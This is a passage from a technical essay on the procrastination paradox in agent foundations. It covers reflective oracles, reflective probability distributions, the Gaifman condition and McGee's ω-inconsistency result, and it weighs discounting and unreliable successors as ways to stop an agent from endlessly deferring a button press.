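The third case avoids the liar paradox. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability above 0.5, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered 1, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering 0 would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers 1 half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.5, which is the borderline case where random answers are allowed. With 0.3 in place of 0.5, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3. The reflective distribution avoids a contradiction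 in the same way, by giving probability 0.3 to the liar sentence with p = 0.3.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle exists that answers all such questions correctly at once. For some finite sets of questions, they also give a more elementary proof. It builds a game with one player for each question and takes the oracle's probabilities from a *Nash equilibrium* of the game, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.

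Reflective oracles are not computable, but they are closer to computable than a halting oracle with unlimited self-knowledge would be. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) shows that one of them is *limit computable*, meaning that a program's guesses can converge to the oracle's odds, as they can for some reflective distributions. It follows that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could use it to compute the odds of the oracle's answer to a question about that program, and then do the opposite. The program would need to compute the odds because if it only asked the question, it would get a random answer, which it couldn't reliably contradict.

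Recent papers still use reflective oracles. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives all players access to the same reflective oracle so that they can reason about each other's strategies without an infinite regress. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, uses one to define an ideal sequence predictor that belongs to its own hypothesis class. Sharing an oracle is a strong assumption for separate players. It is more natural for stages of one agent, which run the same code anyway. The shared oracle serves the same purpose as the shared distribution ℙ in the derivation above.

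### An agent built from an oracle

To make an agent choose between actions 0 and 1, Fallenstein and colleagues turn the choice into a question that the oracle can answer. Let u(0) and u(1) be the utilities of the two actions, each between 0 and 1. A program E works out both and then outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1) / 2.

E outputs 1 with probability above one half if action 1 is better on average, and below one half if action 0 is better. So the agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above one half, and uses the answer as its action. It always takes the better action, and may take either if they are equally good. The agent follows *causal decision theory*, which ranks actions by what they would cause. The environment may contain other agents that use the same oracle, and the agent needs no special theory about them.

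In the button problem, action 1 is to press, which is worth 1, and action 0 is to wait, which is worth 1 if a later stage presses and 0 otherwise. Let e be the probability that the agent's world model assigns to a later press. Then E outputs 1 with probability (1 − e + 1)/2, or 1 − e/2. This is 0.7 when e is 0.6 and 0.5005 when e is 0.999. The agent must press whenever this probability is above one half, which is whenever e is less than 1. If e is exactly 1, the probability is one half, and the agent may press or wait.

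It remains to write a program for "a later stage presses". Call the program for stage n Act(n), with output 1 for a press, and let Ever(n) be a program whose output 1 stands for "stage n or a later stage presses". The stage's rule then amounts to a single call:

> Act(n) = 1 − O(Ever(n+1), 1).

Ever(n) ought to output 1 if either Act(n) or Ever(n+1) does. If it simply ran those two programs, Ever(n+1) would run Ever(n+2), and so on, and the process would not stop unless it came across a press. The oracle's guarantees cover only programs that halt. So instead of running the combined program "Act(n) or Ever(n+1)", Ever(n) uses the oracle to draw a random output with the same odds:

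1. Ask the oracle whether the combined program outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, and toss a fair coin.
2. If the coin lands heads, output the oracle's answer.
3. If it lands tails, ask again with 0.75 if the answer was 1 and with 0.25 if it was 0, toss again, and keep halving the range in this way until the coin lands heads.

This takes two tosses on average, so Ever(n) always halts. It outputs 1 with exactly the same probability as "Act(n) or Ever(n+1)".

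### The button problem with an oracle

Let e(n) be the probability that Ever(n) outputs 1, and suppose that e(n) is below 1 for some n. Since Ever(n) is at least as likely to output 1 as Ever(n+1), e(n+1) is below 1 too. Stage n is then certain to press, so Ever(n) is certain to output 1 and e(n) = 1, a contradiction. Therefore e(n) = 1 for every n.

This is the earlier derivation in a new form, and it again ends with certainty that some stage will press. But it doesn't settle what each stage does. Pressing and waiting both appear to be worth exactly 1, so each stage faces a tie, and the oracle may break it either way. One reflective oracle makes every stage press, another makes every stage toss a coin, and a third makes every stage wait. All three satisfy every condition in the definition.

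With that third oracle, Ever(1) outputs 1 without looking through the days for a press. It queries the oracle on whether "Act(1) or Ever(2)" outputs 1 with probability above 0.5, then perhaps above 0.75, then above 0.875. It receives the answer 1 each time, and outputs 1 as soon as the coin lands heads. These answers are correct. "Act(1) or Ever(2)" does output 1 every time, because Ever(2) outputs 1 for the same reason Ever(1) does. The oracle is right about every program, but each Ever program's output agrees with the next one's without ever having to agree with an actual press.

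The same thing cannot happen with finitely many stages. If there are three, Ever(4) outputs 0 because no stage is left to press. Stage 3 then has to press, so Ever(3) outputs 1 because of a real press, and stages 1 and 2 can safely press or defer. This reasoning doesn't work for an endless sequence, which has no program that outputs 0 because the stages have run out.

This also explains why a theorem that would rule out endless deferral doesn't apply. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when finitely many of their agents interact, they always play a Nash equilibrium. "Nobody ever presses" is not an equilibrium of the button problem, because any stage could raise its real payoff from 0 to 1 by pressing. But the theorem assumes that a halting program computes the payoffs from all the agents' actions, and no program can check infinitely many days and then output that nobody pressed. Ever(n)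 halts only because it uses the oracle's answer about Ever(n+1), and the payoff it outputs is not the real one.

Endless deferral is also possible when Ever is defined directly instead of in this roundabout way. Kusum uses a version of the reflective oracle that also answers questions about programs that might not halt. If a program outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever, the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.2 to 0.5, because the remaining 0.3 can be split between the two outputs in any way. With this oracle, Ever(n) can be a plain search that runs stage n, then stage n+1, and so on, and outputs 1 when it finds a press. If every stage waits, the search never halts, so the oracle may treat its probability of outputting 1 as anything from 0 to 1. If the oracle treats it as 1 for every search, then every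 stage faces a tie, and all of them may wait.

### Forced or merely allowed

The distribution with its threshold rule forces every stage to wait, while the oracle only allows every stage to wait. This difference comes from how the two agents treat ties, so it doesn't show that oracles are the safer basis for an agent.

The threshold agent presses when the probability is strictly below θ, so it waits when the probability equals θ. For θ = 1, this means it waits when pressing and waiting look equally good. The oracle agent may do either in that case, so it avoids the problem that perfect foresight creates for the threshold agent. Every stage can press while correctly believing that a later stage will also press.

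The freedom disappears once pressing carries a penalty. Suppose each oracle agent presses if e(n+1) is below 0.95, waits if it is above, and can choose freely only at exactly 0.95. The stages cannot all press, because e(n+1) would then be 1 and they would all have to wait.

At most one stage can press. By the earlier argument, e(n+1) is never below 0.95, so stage n can press only if e(n+1) is exactly 0.95. Then e(n+2) is also 0.95, since it can't be higher than e(n+1) or lower than 0.95. If stage n+1 had any chance of pressing, that chance would raise e(n+1) above 0.95, so stage n+1 waits, and by the same reasoning so does every later stage. The stages before stage n wait too, because stage n's chance of pressing raises their confidence above 0.95.

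Changing the rule so that a stage presses when the probability is *at or below* θ makes the distribution look more like the free oracle. With θ = 1, every stage then presses, but only because the condition holds whatever the stage believes. With θ = 0.95, one reflective distribution gives every B(n) a probability of exactly 0.95, and under it every stage presses. For every n, this distribution gives probability 0.95 to P('B(n+1)') being at or very slightly below 0.95, in which case all the stages press, and probability 0.05 to its being very slightly above, in which case none do. This works in the same way as the liar sentence, whose probability is also exactly on the borderline. But other reflective distributions give every B(n) a probability of 1, and under those every stage waits.

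| Agent | Can every stage press? | Can every stage wait? |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution, presses below θ | No | Yes, and it must |
| Distribution, presses at or below θ = 0.95 | Yes, if the probability is exactly 0.95 every day | Yes |
| Oracle, no cost of pressing | Yes | Yes |
| Oracle, pressing costs 0.05 | No, at most one stage can | Yes |

Endless deferral is possible in every row. Where pressing is also possible, it depends on how a tie is broken. The agent can't control this, because it depends on which of many equally valid distributions or oracles the agent happens to have. A designer could choose one that makes the agent press the button, but would need to know in advance which task the agent was going to put off. A more systematic remedy is to restrict the goals an agent may have, for instance to those on which very late actions have little effect.

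## How can an agent be confident of a press that happens on no day?

Restricting the agent's goals is one possible remedy. A more direct one would be to forbid the belief that keeps the agent waiting, since that belief looks defective once we look at the probability the distribution assigns to a press on each separate day. Standard probability theory has a rule that forbids it, but no reflective distribution can satisfy that rule.

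### Certain about each day, wrong about all of them

Suppose the threshold θ is 0.95 and, for every n, ℙ gives probability 0.98 to B(n), a press on day n or later. The derivation in the previous section allows this, since it excludes only values below 0.95. For each stage, by reflection, ℙ then gives probability 1 to the agent waiting. It therefore gives probability 0 to a press on day 1, on day 2, and on any other day we can name, but probability 0.98 to a press on *some* day.

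Coherence allows ℙ to give high probability to a press on some day and probability 0 to a press on each particular day. It requires probabilities to add up correctly over finitely many days, so ℙ also gives probability 0 to a press in the first million days. But "some day" covers infinitely many days, and a finite proof cannot combine separate facts about day 1, day 2 and so on into a conclusion about all of them.

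The rule that would connect them is *countable additivity over the numbers*, or the *Gaifman condition*. It requires, for every property φ, that

ℙ(some number has φ) = the limit, as n grows, of ℙ(at least one of 0, 1, …, n has φ).

Someone who tosses a fair coin every day satisfies the condition by expecting heads eventually. The probability of heads by day n approaches 1 as n grows, so the probability of heads on some day must be 1. Beliefs about finite stretches of days therefore determine the belief about the whole sequence. For the button, they would make the probability of a press on some day 0.

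| | By day 1 | By day 2 | By day 10 | On some day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, with a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 1 |
| A press, according to ℙ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The condition also matters for learning. Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) show in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* that distributions which satisfy it, and which don't rule out too many possibilities in advance, can learn general hypotheses in the limit. An outside observer might also give probability 0.98 to a press, but spread it over the days: 0.49 for a first press on day 1, 0.245 for day 2, and half the previous day's probability for each later day. After five idle days, the observer's confidence that a press will ever happen falls to about 0.6, and after ten it is below 0.05.

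Observing the same idle days does not change ℙ, because it already assigned probability 1 to each of them being idle, and observing an event with probability 1 changes no other probability. After a million idle days, ℙ still assigns probability 0.98 to a press. The derivation of endless deferral assumed that every stage has the same beliefs, but in this case stages that update on past idleness would still never press.

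### Days beyond the ordinary numbers

The missing probability belongs to completions of T in which the press happens on a "day" that is not an ordinary number. Take the infinite list "the agent presses on some day", "the agent waits on day 1", "the agent waits on day 2", and so on. A proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of these sentences, and any finite selection is consistent because the press could come after all the days it mentions. The whole list is therefore consistent, so by a basic theorem of logic some structure makes every sentence in it true. That structure contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, followed by extra objects that also satisfy T's axioms for numbers, and the press happens on one of these. The extra objects are the non-standard numbers that the liar sentence already required.

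A comment on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* suggests an informal picture of such numbers. The agent computes an endless series of approximations to its probabilities, and P stands for the whole series. A gap that shrinks towards 0 along the series behaves like a number greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. We can picture the extra days in the same way. An agent with a last day presses on that day, so an agent with one day presses on day 1, one with two days presses on day 2, and so on. "Some stage presses" is true of every agent in this series, but the press eventually moves past any day we choose. If we treat the series 1, 2, 3, … as a single number, we get a day that comes after all the ordinary ones.

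ℙ does obey countable additivity in another sense. As a measure over completions, it gives the union of an infinite sequence of non-overlapping sets the sum of their weights. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* shows that we can give up this property to get completions that contain only ordinary numbers. A completion is *standard* if its only numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, and if P describes a real-valued function in it. The construction starts with a reflective distribution over the sentences that all standard completions share. For each sentence φ, it gives the set of standard completions that contain φ the weight ℙ(φ). The new measure still satisfies a version of the reflection principle, but it is additive only for finitely many sets at a time.

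In this second version, every press has an ordinary date. For each day, the completions with a first press on that day have total weight 0, yet the completions with a press on some day have total weight 0.98. Every sentence has the same probability as in the first version, so the agent waits in both.

### Why we can't add the condition

No reflective distribution satisfies the Gaifman condition, so a designer cannot keep only those that do. The reason is that the probability of B(n) never rises as n grows, and on every day the probability of a later press is at least θ. It therefore either stays above θ forever or reaches θ on some day and stays there.

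Suppose the probability of a press on some day stays above θ forever. By reflection, for each stage, ℙ is certain that the agent waits at that stage. The probability of a press by day n is therefore 0 for every n, so by the Gaifman condition, the probability of a press on some day is also 0. This contradicts the assumption that it is above θ.

**Exactly θ from some day on.**

1. Take any stage n from that day on. For every whole number k, reflection makes ℙ certain that P('B(n+1)') is within 1/k of θ.
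2. By the Gaifman condition, ℙ is certain that this holds for *all* k at once.
3. T proves that a number within 1/k of θ for every k is equal to θ. So ℙ is certain that P('B(n+1)') is exactly θ.
4. Stage n presses only if that value is *below* θ, so ℙ is certain that stage n waits.
5. This holds for every stage from that day on. Applying the Gaifman condition again, ℙ must give probability 0 to any of them pressing. But it gives this probability θ, which is above 0.

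Without the Gaifman condition, the second case is possible, and the mistaken belief takes a different form. With θ = 0.95, ℙ can give probability 0.95 to its own value being slightly below 0.95, in which case every stage presses. ℙ then gives high probability to presses on ordinary days, and additivity fails for the size of the gap between its value and 0.95 instead. ℙ gives probability at least 0.95 to there being some k for which P('B(n+1)') differs from 0.95 by more than 1/k, but probability 0 to this for any particular k.

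Steps 1 to 3 show that, with additivity, knowing a probability to within every margin means knowing it exactly, which the liar sentence rules out. If G is equivalent to "P('G') < 0.3", its probability is 0.3. With additivity, ℙ would assign probability 1 to this value being exactly 0.3, and therefore to G being false, so it would have to assign G probability 0. The conflict therefore arises in any theory in which one can build a liar sentence, with or without buttons. The button example shows that the failure can affect the belief an agent acts on.

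### The same pattern in theories of truth

Vann McGee found a closely related result in 1985 while studying how much like truth a predicate can be. Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, gives a short version. Take a theory that includes some basic arithmetic and a predicate "is true", and suppose that:

- whenever the theory proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is true;
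- it proves that a sentence and its negation are never both true;
- it proves that if A and "A implies B" are true, then B is true;
- it proves that if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true, then "every number has φ" is true.

McGee showed that any such theory is *ω-inconsistent*. For some property, it proves that 0 has it, that 1 has it, that 2 has it, and so on, but it also proves that not every number has it. The theory may still be free of contradictions, but it can't be true of the ordinary numbers alone.

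The proof uses a variant of the liar sentence. Call a sentence *ω-true* if it stays true however many times we put "it is true that" in front of it, and let γ be equivalent to "γ is not ω-true". If γ were ω-true, then γ would be true, and so would "γ is ω-true", which is equivalent to γ's negation. The second assumption rules this out, so the theory proves that γ is not ω-true. This is equivalent to γ, so the theory also proves γ. By the first assumption, it also proves "γ is true", "it is true that γ is true", and so on. So for each particular number of repetitions, the theory proves that γ stays true, but it also proves that γ fails at some number. The belief about the button has the same form, because it rules out a press on each particular day but still holds that there is a press on some day.

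The argument still works if we replace "is true" with "has probability 1", because additivity over the numbers supplies the fourth assumption. Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2024) reach this conclusion in *Axioms for Type-Free Subjective Probability*, the published version of the 2022 paper on exact self-knowledge mentioned earlier. They compare two sets of axioms for a probability predicate that applies to sentences about itself. The axioms with additivity over the numbers are consistent but ω-inconsistent, which they consider "almost as bad as full inconsistency". They recommend the axioms with only finite additivity because these are true under the ordinary interpretation of arithmetic.

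Their additive axioms avoid the outright contradiction derived above because additivity is a sentence inside their theory. A structure with extra numbers can satisfy that sentence, because the limit is then taken over those numbers too. But the Gaifman condition on ℙ concerns the actual limit, taken only over 0, 1, 2 and so on.

Stern also connects McGee's theorem with Löb's. Suppose we add the *ω-rule* to the theory, which infers "every number has φ" from infinitely many separate results about 0, 1, 2 and so on. Löb's theorem then holds for ω-truth. The theory can show that 0 = 1 is not ω-true, and therefore that if it is ω-true, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, the theory then proves 0 = 1. Armstrong had hoped to escape Löb's theorem because confidence weakens with repetition. But under the additive axioms certainty can survive any number of repetitions, so Löb's theorem applies again when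 there are infinitely many.

Degrees of truth lead to a similar problem. *Infinitesimally False* discusses a 1994 result by Greg Restall about a logic in which truth values range from 0 to 1. In this logic, asserting a sentence repeatedly can lower its value, much as confidence weakens when claims are combined. Restall built a sentence R equivalent to "some number of repetitions of R is completely false". If R has value 1, repeating it never lowers its value, so no number of repetitions is completely false and R should have value 0. If R has any value below 1, enough repetitions bring it down to 0, so R should have value 1. The post proposes giving R a value below 1 by less than any ordinary fraction, so that only a non-standard number of repetitions lowers it substantially. It acknowledges that the resulting theory may no longer contain full arithmetic.

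*Probability for the Revision Theory of Truth* (Campbell-Moore, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2019) develops another approach, which Hannes Leitgeb had taken earlier. One starts with a guess about which sentences are true, re-evaluates every sentence using that guess, and repeats the process with the results. The probability of a sentence measures how often it comes out true. The liar sentence alternates between true and false, so its probability is 1/2. A sentence that turns false less and less often gets a higher probability.

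According to Campbell-Moore, Leitgeb's version, which uses the finite rounds, violates the Gaifman condition as badly as the reflective distribution does. For example, if the initial guess classes nothing as true, one can tell which round it is by counting how many times "it is true that" can be put before "0 = 0" with the result still true. "This is round n, for some n" is true in every round, so it gets probability 1. But "This is one of the first million rounds" is true in only a million rounds out of infinitely many, so it gets probability 0.

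Campbell-Moore's own construction does better because it satisfies a suitable version of the Gaifman condition if the probabilities over its possible worlds are countably additive. However, a threshold agent can't use the construction's ranges of probability.

### Is finite additivity a defect?

A probability assignment is *merely finitely additive* if it adds up for finitely many alternatives but not for infinitely many. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in *Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (1996) that someone with such probabilities can know in advance that an experiment will raise their confidence in a hypothesis, whatever the experiment's outcome.

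A coin and a lottery can produce this effect. Someone tosses a fair coin out of an observer's sight, then draws a positive whole number and shows it to them. After heads, the number is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. After tails, it comes from a fair lottery over all the positive whole numbers, in which each has probability 0. The number 7, for example, has probability 1/128 after heads and 0 after tails, so an observer who sees it becomes certain of heads. The same is true of every other number. Before seeing the number, then, the observer gives heads a probability of 1/2 but knows that they will soon be certain of it. If they own a ticket that pays 1 on tails, they would even pay not to see the number, because seeing it would make them regard the ticket as worthless.

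Countable additivity excludes such cases because it makes the present probability an average of the possible later ones. Beliefs that are only finitely additive are a problem for an agent that needs to trust its successors, because a stage can disagree with its successor's conclusion even when it knows in advance what that conclusion will be and that it will rest on more evidence.

The button agent would also accept a set of bets that is sure to lose. Because it gives probability 0.98 to a press ever happening, it considers 0.98 a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if some stage ever presses. It would also give away a ticket that pays 1 if the first press is on day 1, another for day 2, and so on for every day. If a press occurs, the agent collects 1 on its own ticket and pays out 1 on one of the others. If none occurs, no ticket pays, so in both cases the agent loses the 0.98 it paid.

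Defenders of finite additivity, most prominently the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, reply that this loss requires infinitely many bets, which nobody can place. No finite set of bets at the agent's prices guarantees a loss. If the agent gives away tickets for only the first million days, for example, it makes a profit when the press comes later. De Finetti also thought it reasonable to believe in a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, whereas countable additivity requires a believer to favour some finite set of tickets heavily. Long-run frequencies also violate countable additivity, as the numbered rounds in Leitgeb's construction illustrate.

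Hutter and colleagues report a related objection, that all real experience is finite and so never requires countable additivity. They answer that limits are often easier to study first, and that the condition helps find good probabilities for finite problems.

Additivity, or the Gaifman condition, would also force a coherent reasoner to be certain that T is consistent, which T itself can't prove. This is because T can prove of each number, one at a time, that it does not encode a proof of a contradiction in T. So any coherent distribution that keeps some doubt about everything T leaves open, as the limiting beliefs of a logical inductor do, must violate the Gaifman condition. Hutter and colleagues likewise find the condition incompatible with giving every satisfiable sentence a positive probability.

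These replies are good reasons to think that a sensible reasoner may lack countable additivity, but they give less support to the belief that the button will be pressed. In de Finetti's lottery some ticket wins, and the believer has no idea which. The button is never pressed, so although the distribution ℙ is right about each day, it is wrong about the one sentence that the decision depends on.

The agent is idle from the first day, not only at infinity, because of a belief that no finite number of days could correct. This responds to a commenter on *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, who found the paradox hard to take seriously because so many methods of reasoning fail on infinite problems and such problems seemed unlikely to arise.

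Finite additivity makes that belief possible, but it doesn't force the agent to wait. Endless deferral follows from coherence, reflection and the threshold rule alone. A designer who wants the button pressed can't add countable additivity, because it is incompatible with reflection, and so has to change something else, such as how accurately each stage knows its own probabilities.

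## Can weaker self-knowledge, discounting or unreliable successors prevent deferral?

An agent with a reflective distribution waits because it knows its own probabilities too well to doubt that a later stage will press the button. Ways to repair this include changing what the agent knows about itself, what it values, how reliable its successors are, or how many successors it has.

### Blurred reflection

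Choose a fixed margin ε, such as 0.1, and weaken the outer reflection principle:

> If a < ℙ(φ) < b, then ℙ(a − ε < P('φ') < b + ε) = 1.

The distribution is now sure of its own probabilities only to within ε. Keep the rule that stage n presses exactly when P('B(n+1)') < θ, where B(n+1) is the sentence "some stage presses on day n+1 or later", and repeat the threshold argument:

1. Suppose ℙ(B(n+1)) is below θ − ε on some day n. Then ℙ(B(n+2)) is below θ − ε as well, because B(n+2) implies B(n+1).
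2. By the blurred principle, ℙ is certain that P('B(n+2)') is below θ.
3. So ℙ is certain that stage n+1 presses, which makes ℙ(B(n+1)) equal to 1. This contradicts line 1.

The argument now shows only that ℙ(B(n+1)) is at least θ − ε. With θ = 0.95 and ε = 0.1, the agent must be at least 85% confident of a later press, but a stage that is 90% confident is below the threshold, so it presses. Line 2 fails for this stage because the agent knows only that tomorrow's probability is between 0.8 and 1. Tomorrow's stage might or might not press, so today's stage can consistently doubt that it will.

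Removing a contradiction doesn't prove that a distribution with these values exists, but an adapted version of the fixed-point proof supplies one for the principle as stated. In this construction, ℙ is a mixture of an accurate part with weight 0.9 and a mistaken part with weight 0.1. The accurate part describes every B(n) as having probability 0.9, so in it every stage presses. The mistaken part describes every B(n) as having probability 0.97, so in it every stage waits. Together they give each B(n) a probability of 0.9, and the mistake is smaller than ε. Since 0.9 is below the threshold, every stage actually presses.

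This success is rather artificial. The designer had to know in advance that the B(n) were the sentences to blur, and with that knowledge could have told the agent to press. Blurring also permits a press without guaranteeing one, because every ordinary reflective distribution satisfies the blurred principle too, and an agent that uses one waits forever.

In an online discussion, a participant trying to break Fallenstein's proof suggested a blurred principle that the distribution would believe: if P('φ') is between a and b, then P assigns probability 1 to P('φ') being between a − ε and b + ε. The participant hoped that such a distribution could no longer establish that its confidence in a press was above 1 − ε.

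A reply showed that if we replace "probability 1" with "probability above 1 − ε" in this principle, the ordinary reflective distribution already believes every instance of it. Suppose ℙ assigned positive probability to an exception. It would then assign positive probability to P('φ') being between a and b, so ℙ(φ) would be in that range, endpoints included. By outer reflection, ℙ would assign probability 1 to P('φ') being in the wider range, and also to P giving this fact a probability above 1 − ε. That leaves no probability for an exception. The agent still waits, so believing these instances does not stop deferral.

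To reason about its successors in general, an agent would need one statement that covers all sentences at once. One participant recalled that Christiano had a proof that this is impossible when ε is small enough. Another sketched the idea of the proof, but asked for someone to check it and thought it might rule out only a slightly stronger principle. Someone also suggested letting ε vary from sentence to sentence, but nobody had a good rule for choosing it.

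The sketch depends on a fact about fixed points. Benyamini and Sternfeld (1983), in *Spheres in infinite-dimensional normed spaces are Lipschitz contractible*, proved that in any infinite-dimensional space with a notion of length, some map from the unit ball to itself moves every point by at least a fixed distance. The map is *Lipschitz*, meaning it never stretches distances by more than a fixed factor. Lin and Sternfeld (1985), in *Convex sets with the lipschitz fixed point property are compact*, showed that a convex set has such a map exactly when, for some radius, no finite number of balls of that radius can cover it.

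Coherent distributions form a set of this kind if we measure the distance between two of them by their largest disagreement on any sentence. T has infinitely many completions, and any two of them disagree completely about some sentence, so finitely many small balls can't cover them all. The existence proof for reflective distributions avoids this problem because it requires closeness on only one sentence at a time, while a single margin for all sentences requires closeness on all of them at once. This makes the suspected impossibility plausible, but proving it would still require turning one of these maps into a liar sentence.

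A computable agent can have blurred self-knowledge. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) proves that a logical inductor knows its own current probabilities to within a margin that shrinks to 0 over time, with confidence that approaches 1. On any given day, the margin is still above 0 and the confidence is still below 1.

### More self-knowledge

One could instead strengthen the distribution's self-knowledge by having it assign high probability to the claim that its own probabilities are accurate. Let R be the sentence "P is coherent, and whenever P('φ') is strictly between a and b, P gives probability 1 to that fact". R combines self-coherence with an *inner reflection principle*, a version of the reflection principle to which the distribution itself can try to assign probability. No coherent distribution that satisfies outer reflection can give R positive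 probability.

The proof uses the liar sentence G that is equivalent to "P('G') < 1":

1. Suppose R is true and P('G') is below 1. By R, P gives probability 1 to "P('G') < 1". That is equivalent to G, so P('G') = 1, a contradiction. R therefore implies that P('G') = 1, and so that G is false.
2. T can prove this implication. So if ℙ(R) were 0.01, ℙ would give at least 0.01 to G being false, and ℙ(G) would be at most 0.99.
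3. By outer reflection, ℙ would then be certain that P('G') < 1. That is equivalent to G, so ℙ(G) would be 1, which contradicts line 2.

The same argument rules out giving R even a probability of one in a billion. A reflective distribution is certain of G, which is false, and any nonzero credence in R would reveal this error.

The result ruled out a plan by Christiano, Fallenstein and a collaborator, who had hoped to build a distribution that gave its own reflection principle a positive probability. The distribution could then have conditioned on the principle and repeated the process to gain more insight into itself. But a distribution can't usefully condition on something to which it gives probability 0. A coherent distribution can satisfy an inner reflection principle if it gives up the outer one, but then its beliefs about its own accuracy aren't guaranteed to be true.

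Even if the plan had worked, it wouldn't have got the button pressed. The new distribution would still have been coherent and satisfied outer reflection, which is all the threshold argument requires. The result removes a general reason for the agent to trust its successors.

### Valuing late presses less

A utility is *continuous* if, for any tolerance, there is a day after which the agent's actions can't change the utility by more than that tolerance. The goal "the button is pressed eventually" is discontinuous because, however many days pass without a press, later actions can still decide between complete success and complete failure. For example, an agent that presses only on day 1,000,000 and an agent that never presses behave identically for 999,999 days, but only the first achieves the goal.

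Discounting makes the utility function continuous. Suppose each stage values a press k days ahead at 0.9 to the power k. Pressing now is worth 1, while waiting is worth at most 0.9, even to a stage that is certain tomorrow's stage will press. So every stage presses, whatever it believes about its successors.

Beliefs matter again if pressing reduces the payoff by more than a day's delay does. If pressing reduces it by 0.2, pressing now is worth 0.8, so a stage that expects a press tomorrow waits for the 0.9. Only a fairly early press can justify waiting, because a press 44 or more days away is worth less than 0.01. Believing that a press will happen while giving each particular day probability 0 no longer justifies waiting. The expected value of waiting is then 0, so the stage presses.

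In *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, Jessica Taylor reports Fallenstein's suggestion to restrict reflective-oracle agents to continuous utilities and then prove that they act optimally. Taylor thinks such a proof is probably possible, and the button problem shows why. Without discounting, a program that searches day by day for a press might never halt. With discounting, it can check one day at a time, continuing after each day with probability 0.9 and otherwise stopping. It outputs 1 if it finds a press before it stops. It finds a press k days ahead with probability 0.9 to the power k, which is exactly the discounted value of that press, and it checks at most ten days on average.

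Discounting also helps agents that use proofs. Fallenstein and Soares compare an action with the fallback by their total discounted utilities. After any day, the remaining days can add only a limited amount to either total, so if the action is worse, the difference can be seen after finitely many days. Fallenstein's sequence of sound theories lets an agent trust its successors about claims of this sort, so the agent can keep approving self-modifications indefinitely.

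Discounting also makes the agent care less about the distant future, and Taylor is unsure whether we would want that. She asks whether a wonderful human civilisation that lasted for some finite time and then died could be almost as good as one that lasted indefinitely. A continuous utility function implies that it could, if the time is long enough. If the discount is 1% a year, everything after the first 459 years is worth less than 1% of the total. With a discount of 0.1%, this is true after about 4,600 years.

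A smaller discount also does less to prevent deferral. If the discount is 0.1% a day and pressing carries a penalty of 0.05, a stage is willing to wait up to 51 days for someone else to press. This delay may be acceptable for a button, but it shows a tradeoff between patience and promptness.

### Successors that fail or slip

Discounting changes the agent's goal, but a risk that the button will break can have a similar effect without changing it. Suppose there is a 1% chance each night that the button breaks for good. If pressing has no downside, every stage presses, because waiting offers at most a 0.99 chance of success. If stages instead wait whenever they think the chance of later success is above 0.95, a stage that expects tomorrow's stage to press will wait. But the stages can't all keep waiting while each assigns later success a probability above 0.95.

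Suppose every stage waited. By outer reflection, ℙ would assign probability 1 to each particular stage waiting. A later press could then happen only if the button survived past every day we could name. Its chance of surviving is 37% for 100 nights and about 0.004% for 1,000, and it keeps falling toward 0. The probability of a later press would therefore have to be 0, but waiting requires it to be above 0.95. This argument needs probabilities to add up over only finitely many days, so it holds for a reflective distribution even though the Gaifman condition doesn't.

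If the stages predict one another correctly, one of them presses every sixth day, and the first press comes on day 6 at the latest if the button survives. A stage waits when the next press is five days away, because that press has a 95.1% chance of happening, and presses when it is six days away, because the chance is then only 94.1%. The argument does not cover exact ties, where ℙ can leave a stage's action uncertain, but a rule of pressing at ties fixes this.

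This remedy works only if the danger continues. Suppose the risk is 1% on the first night and halves every night after that. The total risk is then below 2%, so the button has at least a 98% chance of lasting forever, and ℙ can again assign 98% probability to a press that never happens. An agent that became very good at protecting itself and its equipment would therefore lose its reason to act.

Random *presses* have a different effect. Suppose every stage means to wait but has a 1% chance of hitting the button by accident. The chance of a press is 63% within 100 days and 99% within 459 days, and it approaches 100% over time. Each stage is therefore certain of a later press and leaves the task to a future accident, which takes 100 days on average. The stages defer as much as before, but their belief that the button will be pressed later is now true. This helps little with more complicated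 tasks, such as curing a disease, which an agent is very unlikely to complete by accident.

A forum commenter proposed an agent that combines both kinds of unreliability. It chooses an action a with probability proportional to p(a)·exp(α·E[U|a]), where p(a) is its initial tendency to take the action, E[U|a] is the action's expected utility, and α measures how reliably it picks the better option. When asked about the procrastination paradox, the commenter said that a successor always has some chance of not pressing, so pressing would be worthwhile at some point, depending on how much the agent valued a later press.

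That reason isn't enough by itself. If the agent presses with probability 0.5 at each later stage, the chance that it fails to press at all of the next twenty is less than one in a million, and with no last day a later press is certain. The agent does press eventually, but it does so because its own choice is noisy. If pressing lowers utility by 0.05, the agent has the same initial tendency toward both actions, and a later press is certain, then it presses at each stage with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.05α)).

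| α | Chance of a press each day | Average time until a press |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38% | 2.6 days |
| 100 | 0.67% | 149 days |
| 200 | 0.0045% | 60 years |

The better the agent is at choosing, the longer it waits to press the button. This is awkward because the commenter wanted to model an agent that defers to successors with a *higher* α than its own.

### Making the chain of stages end

A last day ends the deferral, but under the threshold rule only the last stage presses the button, so an agent with 10,000 days waits until day 10,000. With a 1% risk of breakage each night, the agent presses much earlier, on day 4. Counting back from the last day, every sixth stage would press (days 10,000, 9,994, 9,988 and so on), and day 4 is the earliest of these.

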